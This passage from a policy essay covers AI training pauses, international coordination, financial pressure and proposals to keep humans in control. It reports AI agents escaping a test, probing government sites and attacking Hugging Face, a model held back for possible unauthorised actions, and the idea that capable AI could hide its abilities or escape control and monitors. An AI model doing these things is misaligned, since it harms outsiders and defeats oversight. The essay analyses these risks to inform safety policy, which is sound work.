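| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models meant for release | Training and testing of the newest models, and their use with software tools |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for some work | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers |
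| What changed | Stronger barriers around test environments, wider monitoring, more alignment training | No live internet access in training the most advanced models, faster shutdown, a safety review at each stage |

After August, OpenAI's automated monitors were supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Unless staff could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By November, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

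These safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. With the same number of chips, it could therefore do about a sixth less work with those models. After about twelve weeks, the lost work would equal that of a two-week stop, and the losses would continue for as long as the monitoring did.

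The pauses themselves lasted about 25 days in total and delayed progress very little. If METR's time horizon had been doubling every 3.6 months and the pauses had stopped all progress, a model that would have reached a horizon of 27 hours would have reached 23 hours instead. The true effect was probably smaller, because much of OpenAI's work continued. The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause. Nolan reports that on 28 August it had also begun training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

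A sceptic could add that OpenAI was short of chips. In September it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of chips loses less by pausing training, since it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. But OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and some of its training stayed on hold after the two weeks. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

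At the end of September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI worried that it might do things nobody had authorised, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it may have been partly for show. The delay was still a commercial sacrifice, though a short one, because GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November.

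OpenAI then took some steps that could make its promises easier to check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November the company began letting four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its alignment work and safeguards from inside, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains. These groups can learn much more than the public can, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop.

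Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, froze the settings of some training environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, 北京商报 reports. But in August it argued that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had itself called for a way to pause. It could consistently want a pause mechanism for later and think its current models safe enough, but its response shows how hard it would be for two companies to agree on when to use one.

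### Washington, Beijing and the wider world

The Trump administration was willing to hold back individual models but not the industry. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His conclusion follows only if China would refuse to pause even jointly with the United States. Carlsmith fears that statements like this could be self-fulfilling.

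Later that month Trump met President Xi Jinping, and they agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Trump's reason is hard to reconcile with Bessent's, because a country that is far ahead risks less by slowing down briefly than one whose rival is about to overtake it.

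The agreement does not limit what either country may build. It could still help, because a government that hears promptly about accidents in the other country may come to believe its rival fears the same things. It is also the closest the two governments have come to the international effort that the AI employees requested in July, though it is much less than the employees wanted. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same week, called for common measurements and incident reports across countries, with the United States taking the lead.

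Other attempts at international cooperation lacked at least one of the two most important countries, the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call did not require companies to slow the training of new models. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

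Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can bring governments together and embarrass them, but he cannot make the United States or China accept inspectors. A year is fast for the United Nations, but it is longer than the AI Futures Project's estimate of America's lead over China.

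Activists who had no influence over governments turned to the courts. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The lawsuit gives them leverage that earlier campaigners lacked, because a judge can order a company to stop. To win, they would have to persuade the judge that building a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice, and a win would surely lead to years of appeals.

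Unfortunately, the lawsuit could also discourage executives from warning people about AI's risks, because lawyers will advise them to warn less if plaintiffs can use the warnings against their companies. But securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell investors about serious risks, perhaps including existential ones.

### Money against slowing down

Many people would lose money if AI slowed down, including people who have never used it. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. If a halt cut the value of AI-related shares by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10% even if no other share moved. A president who ordered a halt would have to explain the losses to people with retirement savings, who would not see the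 disasters it had prevented.

The companies have also become more exposed to pressure from investors. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market debut on record, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect enormous growth, and they can now drive down Anthropic's share price within minutes if it announces a pause. But they would also lose heavily if one of its models caused a disaster, so a short pause to fix a known danger might reassure them. They have much less reason to accept a long pause that mainly benefits other people.

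The industry also uses its money to influence lawmakers. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who has written AI safety legislation, accuses technology companies of saying one thing publicly and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits, according to Axios. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, such as a policy of publicly reporting serious incidents. It later agreed to admit outside assessors, which suggests that it accepts some scrutiny. But because this arrangement is voluntary, OpenAI can end it whenever it becomes inconvenient, including during a race, when an audit law would still bind the company.

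Some of the money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such spending can matter a lot because few people vote mainly on AI. A candidate who supports a popular AI law may lose far more votes than they gain if a committee then spends millions on advertisements about something else.

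Neither investors nor lobbyists prevented OpenAI's pauses or the government's orders. Financial interests seem to have been a weak obstacle to restrictions that lasted a few weeks and followed an obvious danger. They would probably be a much stronger obstacle to a halt lasting years, because it would invalidate the assumptions behind share prices.

### Short pauses alone and long pauses together

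OpenAI could pause because it was able to decide alone and expected to benefit. If its agents had attacked more outsiders, OpenAI would have faced angry customers, lawsuits and perhaps new government restrictions. An airline has similar reasons to ground its planes after finding a fault, and doesn't need its competitors to ground theirs. In a joint pause, each company would give up revenue mainly to reduce a danger to everyone.

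OpenAI's rivals had little chance to pause in response. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause after it had ended, and its September pause five days after it began and six days before it ended. If OpenAI had offered in advance to stop for three months provided Google and Anthropic did the same, their answers would have revealed a lot about whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. No company has publicly made such an offer.

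Companies may also need the government's help to coordinate a slowdown. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement warned that doing so would raise problems under antitrust law, which restricts competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Companies would also want proof that the others had stopped. A government could permit the agreement and send inspectors, which is roughly what the employees wanted it to prepare for.

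By the autumn the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures to change companies' incentives, and promised concrete proposals soon. On 30 November Altman and Brockman went a little further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI may well stop at some future level of capability, but it has no plan to stop now.

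The lack of a joint pause so far is only weak evidence that one is impossible. For three years most of the people asking for a pause were outsiders, and the first leading company joined them in June 2026. Rival governments have often taken years to agree to limit weapons they both feared. But at the rate METR measured, AI's time horizon roughly triples every six months, so if negotiations take years, they will concern much more capable systems than the ones that frightened the companies in July.

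## Ways to keep choices open while AI advances

AI keeps improving while governments and companies negotiate, so some researchers look for measures that don't depend on stopping it. Most of their proposals would work today because AI companies still need staff, customers, chips and legal permission, but fewer would work once AI no longer needed people. The others could still give people more time, which is valuable if they use it to build lasting protections, though such protections can also keep the wrong people in power.

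### Using leverage before it runs out

Mohseni draws six recommendations from the bargaining model, all meant for use while people still have leverage. The last column of the table gives a rough judgment of how well each would work afterwards.

| Recommendation | Reason in the model | Once AI no longer needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Track how much AI depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is | Dependence decides whether trade can protect people | Too late to be a warning |
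| Keep the ability to impose costs on AI | It is the only leverage left when dependence ends | Works if the costs keep pace with AI's output |
| Bind AI to future terms while people can still halt it | Later terms would reflect AI's greater bargaining power | Works if a more capable AI can't escape the terms |
| Never base a halt on capability alone | Capable AI would gain by hiding its ability | Matters only if people can still halt it |
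| Penalise misaligned AI enough to stop it spreading, and use outside monitors | Misaligned systems keep resources that aligned ones give to people | Works while the monitors stay competent and independent |
| Ask who benefits from control of computing | Leverage belongs to whoever holds the chokepoint | The chokepoint is gone if AI can make its own chips |

A threat of fixed size matters less as AI grows. An off switch in every AI chip would remain effective, because it would cover the same fraction of chips however many there were. But an AI that made its own chips could leave the switch out. Until that happened, whoever controlled the switches would have leverage over everyone who relied on AI, and might use it to stay in power.

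Penalties work only if monitors catch enough misaligned systems. Suppose again that aligned systems leave people 20% of the resources they control. Monitors who catch half of the misaligned systems must then take at least 40% of what each one has, and monitors who catch a quarter must take at least 80%. If they catch fewer than one in five, even taking everything is not enough. Mohseni expects detection to become harder as AI grows more capable, so better detection probably matters more than harsher penalties.

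AI companies have begun trying outside monitoring on a small scale. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reported that the leading companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. It warned that the promise might achieve little if evaluators lacked resources or influence over decisions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) then announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for models that undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. They planned to study whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

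Less than three weeks later, Apollo reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) says this might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, so outsiders will know how far to trust the result. OpenAI narrowed the access while it still needed the goodwill of governments and the public, and a company that didn't need that goodwill would have less reason to let evaluators in.

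### Promises that have to bind a stronger party

People can write good terms for AI while they are strong, but those terms have to hold after people have become weak. Mohseni points out that a commitment device would have to bind an AI that may be able to outthink whoever enforces the commitment. Promises by AI companies raise a milder version of this problem, and some recent ones had no one to enforce them even at the start.

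On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a commitment to internal safety controls that they called "morally binding". According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it left audits to the companies' own boards. It also gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties, so a company that broke it would risk little more than embarrassment.

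OpenAI made stronger promises to state attorneys general when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, argues that the July escape tested those promises. OpenAI's staff had to decide how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it and how soon to resume work afterwards. The promises cover decisions like these, and OpenAI's non-profit parent kept full control over them. The promises did not prevent the agents from taking more than 17,000 actions in their attack on Hugging Face, an AI platform. But public officials with legal powers can demand an explanation, which nobody can do under the White House commitment.

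Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, opens *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to stop people with power from taking more. Madison's answer was to divide power among rivals who would each have a reason to resist the others. Similarly, a promise to protect people from AI is more likely to last if several strong parties would lose by breaking it. For example, changing the core rules of a powerful AI system could require the consent of several governments and companies, each with its own AI to check the others' work. This could still fail if all of them came to prefer a world in which people had no say.

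A lasting agreement can also preserve bad terms. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment that would have made the date earlier. If two governments and a few companies wrote permanent rules for AI in 2027, most people would have to live under rules they had no part in making. It would be safer to make only the procedure for changing the rules permanent, so that the rules themselves can be corrected.

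### What AI may decide and own

Kulveit and colleagues propose that people measure how much influence they are losing, limit what AI may do, strengthen their own influence, and learn to align a whole society of people and AI systems. The limits would include human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue to help pay for human participation.

Governments already reserve some decisions for people:

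- European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone.
- Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, but may not let it determine the sentence.
- American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which still allows some weapons to select their own targets.
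- The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Rules like these protect the final decision better than the thinking that leads up to it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. A law reserving the vote for human councillors would have made no difference. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive who keeps receiving good advice from an AI until the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want high standards for how well humans can understand AI systems or their outputs in areas such as law. People would also need time to use that understanding and permission to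 reject the AI's advice.

If some decisions are reserved for humans, competition will probably erode that rule fastest in armies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries used them first. A country with slow human judges does not risk defeat in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to evade any limit that gives up a lot of value, so limits on AI in courts and elections may last longer than limits on AI in weapons or trading.

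Even if AI could do everything, a law requiring human judges would still make the state depend on people. The law would hold only while somebody enforced it, but the judges would have a strong reason to defend it. They might also become a privileged group that protects its own position more than everyone else's rights. Fixed terms and selection by lot, as with juries, would make that less likely.

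Limits on ownership address a different danger, that AI systems could support themselves. Axios reported that Ball has described "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. Utah and Idaho already deny AI legal personhood, which makes it harder for a system to own anything in its own name, though a person or company could still hold property for it. Mohseni's finding that misaligned systems spread faster assumes that AI systems keep resources, which an effective ban on ownership would prevent. Salib and Goldstein want nearly the opposite, because an AI that owned property would have something to lose in a conflict with people. Their proposal suits a period in which AI still gains from trading with people, while a ban could slow the arrival of AI that no longer gains from that trade.

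### Building tools instead of agents

In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He wants companies to instead build powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. For example, a program could be superb at designing drugs but useless at everything else, or it could answer questions on any subject without acting on its own.

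Aguirre thinks the usual safeguards miss much of the problem. Keep The Future Human explains that developers can train a model to refuse to help build a bomb, but this does nothing about the loss of jobs or the concentration of power, which follow from uses that developers allow and profit from. A tool that cannot act alone still needs somebody to run it, so Aguirre's proposal would preserve some of AI's dependence on people. Most other measures only prepare for the end of that dependence.

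*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, objects that AI could in theory remain a mere tool, but that competition makes this almost impossible. The leading systems of 2026 already work as agents, which supports the objection. Programmers can also turn a general model into an agent with ordinary software that feeds its answers back to it and lets it use a computer. A regulator would therefore have to watch how people used general models, or prevent companies from training very capable ones. Aguirre also wants limits on computing power, so his proposal comes close to halting development of the most capable systems.

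At least one company, OpenAI, has moved slightly in his direction. In October 2025 it said it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes a later post in which OpenAI expected AI to do a significant part of its research "in tandem with our own researchers". OpenAI could reverse this change of aim. Even if every company built only tools, the tools would serve whoever owned them, and a small group with excellent tools could need other people as little as an independent AI would.

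### Dividends and ownership

If AI takes most jobs, people will need another source of income. Rodriguez and Cox report that in Kokotajlo's Plan A, countries keep economic growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and letting companies trade the right to use it. Under the plan, the proceeds pay for a dividend to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues object that people who live on such payments depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

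Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982, but the state's constitution protects only the fund's capital, not the yearly payment. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of that year's dividend to help close a budget gap. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year, ruling that the dividend had to compete for money with everything else in the budget. The next governor won office in 2018 after promising larger payments. Although residents could not stop the cut, they could vote against politicians who supported it. A government that no longer needed their votes could cut the payments whenever it liked.

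Giving people shares in AI companies would protect them better than a yearly payment if courts treated the shares as private property. Shares can also carry votes, though millions of small owners rarely act together and usually leave the voting to fund managers. People could keep their shares after they were no longer useful as workers, but only as long as courts enforced their ownership. If governments protected existing shareholdings before spreading ownership more widely, they would also entrench today's owners.

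Some AI companies promise people access to AI, which gives them less control than ownership would. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) presents a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out that Altman's version of spreading power gives everyone access to AI, which OpenAI could keep supplying. A subscriber can do more than before, but the company can change the model, raise the price or close the account. Several competing suppliers would reduce that power over customers, but they would also be more likely to race each other.

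### Defences that leave people with less to lose

Defensive technology, such as secure software, vaccines, protected power grids and stores of food, makes it harder for people or AI systems to do harm. In Mohseni's model, it would reduce how much people would lose if bargaining failed. If they would lose a tenth of their old wellbeing instead of half, even an AI with all the bargaining power would leave them with about nine tenths of it, whether or not it needed anything from them.

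Defences could keep working after people have lost their leverage, which few other measures can do. But they would have to protect people from attacks and also from losing land and energy to richer buyers. Secure software cannot stop an AI-run company from outbidding a town for its electricity. Governments could reserve enough farmland and power for people, but they would then have to stop anyone from selling it.

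The largest current effort concerns software. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure in October 2026 and people hurried to repair them before attackers could use them. Such work succeeds if defenders get the best AI first and can fix flaws as quickly as it finds them. Ball expects other dangerous abilities to follow and require their own urgent projects, so each success mostly gives people more time before the next danger.

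Opinions differ on how widely developers should share powerful AI with defenders. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that spreading power widely makes the future safer because more people can take part in a "resilience ecosystem". Aguirre thinks that openly releasing very powerful systems and hoping for the best is even worse than relying on safeguards. Wide sharing makes most sense for abilities that help defenders more than attackers. A tool that repairs code fits better than one that designs viruses, even if both have peaceful uses.

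### AI that helps people deliberate and bargain

Kulveit and colleagues also want to give people more influence. They suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. They would invest in better forecasting, such as markets in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy.

In 2024 a Google DeepMind team published an experiment that used an AI system called the Habermas Machine to help groups deliberate. Small groups in Britain wrote their views on contested questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support, then revised it in response to the group's criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward.

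A 56% preference is a modest lead, but an AI mediator can serve thousands of groups at once. The experiment shows that AI can help people find words they agree on, though the participants' agreements were not binding. A company or government that controlled the mediator could tilt many discussions slightly in its favour, so public bodies would need to be able to inspect the system and switch to another.

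In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members would have less to gain from racing than executives or presidents do. But an assembly independent of governments would have no police or inspectors, so governments would have to promise to obey it while they could still control the companies.

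Fast and patient AI delegates could help people bargain for a larger share while AI still needed people. After that, even the best delegates could not win concessions that AI had no reason to make. People would also have to trust that their delegates were loyal, so by then this remedy too would depend on alignment.

The fourth kind of remedy in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling picture of a society where AI is very capable and people still have real influence. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", ways to keep a whole civilisation of people and AI systems aligned with human values. This remedy could last if the research succeeded, but so far the term mainly describes an unsolved problem.

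### Whether AI companies plan to hand over control

The lack of such a picture led to a public dispute in late 2026. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes handoverism, the view that humanity will survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. One person who builds AI told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option after superintelligence. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls a similar view the "silent consensus". He said in a lecture that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

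Some people defend handing civilisation over to AI. According to Mills, supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which people should accept once evidence shows they are safer than human drivers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo, who quotes this, asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and when most of humanity would get to consent. The comparison with cars is also weak, because regulators can count crashes and order a bad model off the road. Nobody could compare several handovers of civilisation, and an AI in charge might be able to refuse a recall.

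On 25 November, Mills reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills cited Amodei's remark that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in safety-critical cases, and an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

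Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes even if it could govern more efficiently. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he believes people should surrender their free will to AI. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. He also said that people must supervise AI that helps build its successors, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing their products.

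Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Amodei may well be sincere, but his distinction becomes hard to maintain as AI takes on more tasks. An AI that drafts a ministry's rules, answers its letters and allocates its budget is doing most of the ministry's work, even though each job is only a task.

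Sam Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and on 30 November OpenAI responded by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the company as saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI also argued that people might be unable to control a perfectly aligned AI that was far beyond their understanding.

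Mowshowitz thinks none of this amounts to a plan. He argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to a handover he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. His example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for people to use AI monitoring to stay in control and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak's approach would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz concludes that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better solution.

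His claim is strongest for systems far more capable than people, because reserved decisions, dividends and AI delegates all depend on someone who can overrule the AI or on an AI that is willing to obey. It is weaker for AI near human level, because people could still combine several protections. OpenAI's limits also go part of the way toward not building superintelligence, so the two sides partly disagree about where to stop and who decides when to go further. Companies that profit from a looser limit should not make that decision alone. Not building superintelligence has drawbacks too, because governments would need much of the surveillance and enforcement power that an international halt requires. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than a badly aligned AI could reasonably reject Mowshowitz's ranking.

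A company could also hand over control without any executive planning or favouring it. *Machine organizations* describes an "implicit handoff", in which a company comes to run largely through its own model in ways that outsiders cannot see. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research wants governments to require companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would put Mohseni's advice to track dependence into practice, and regulators could ask for them now, while the companies still have enough human staff to explain what the AI is doing.
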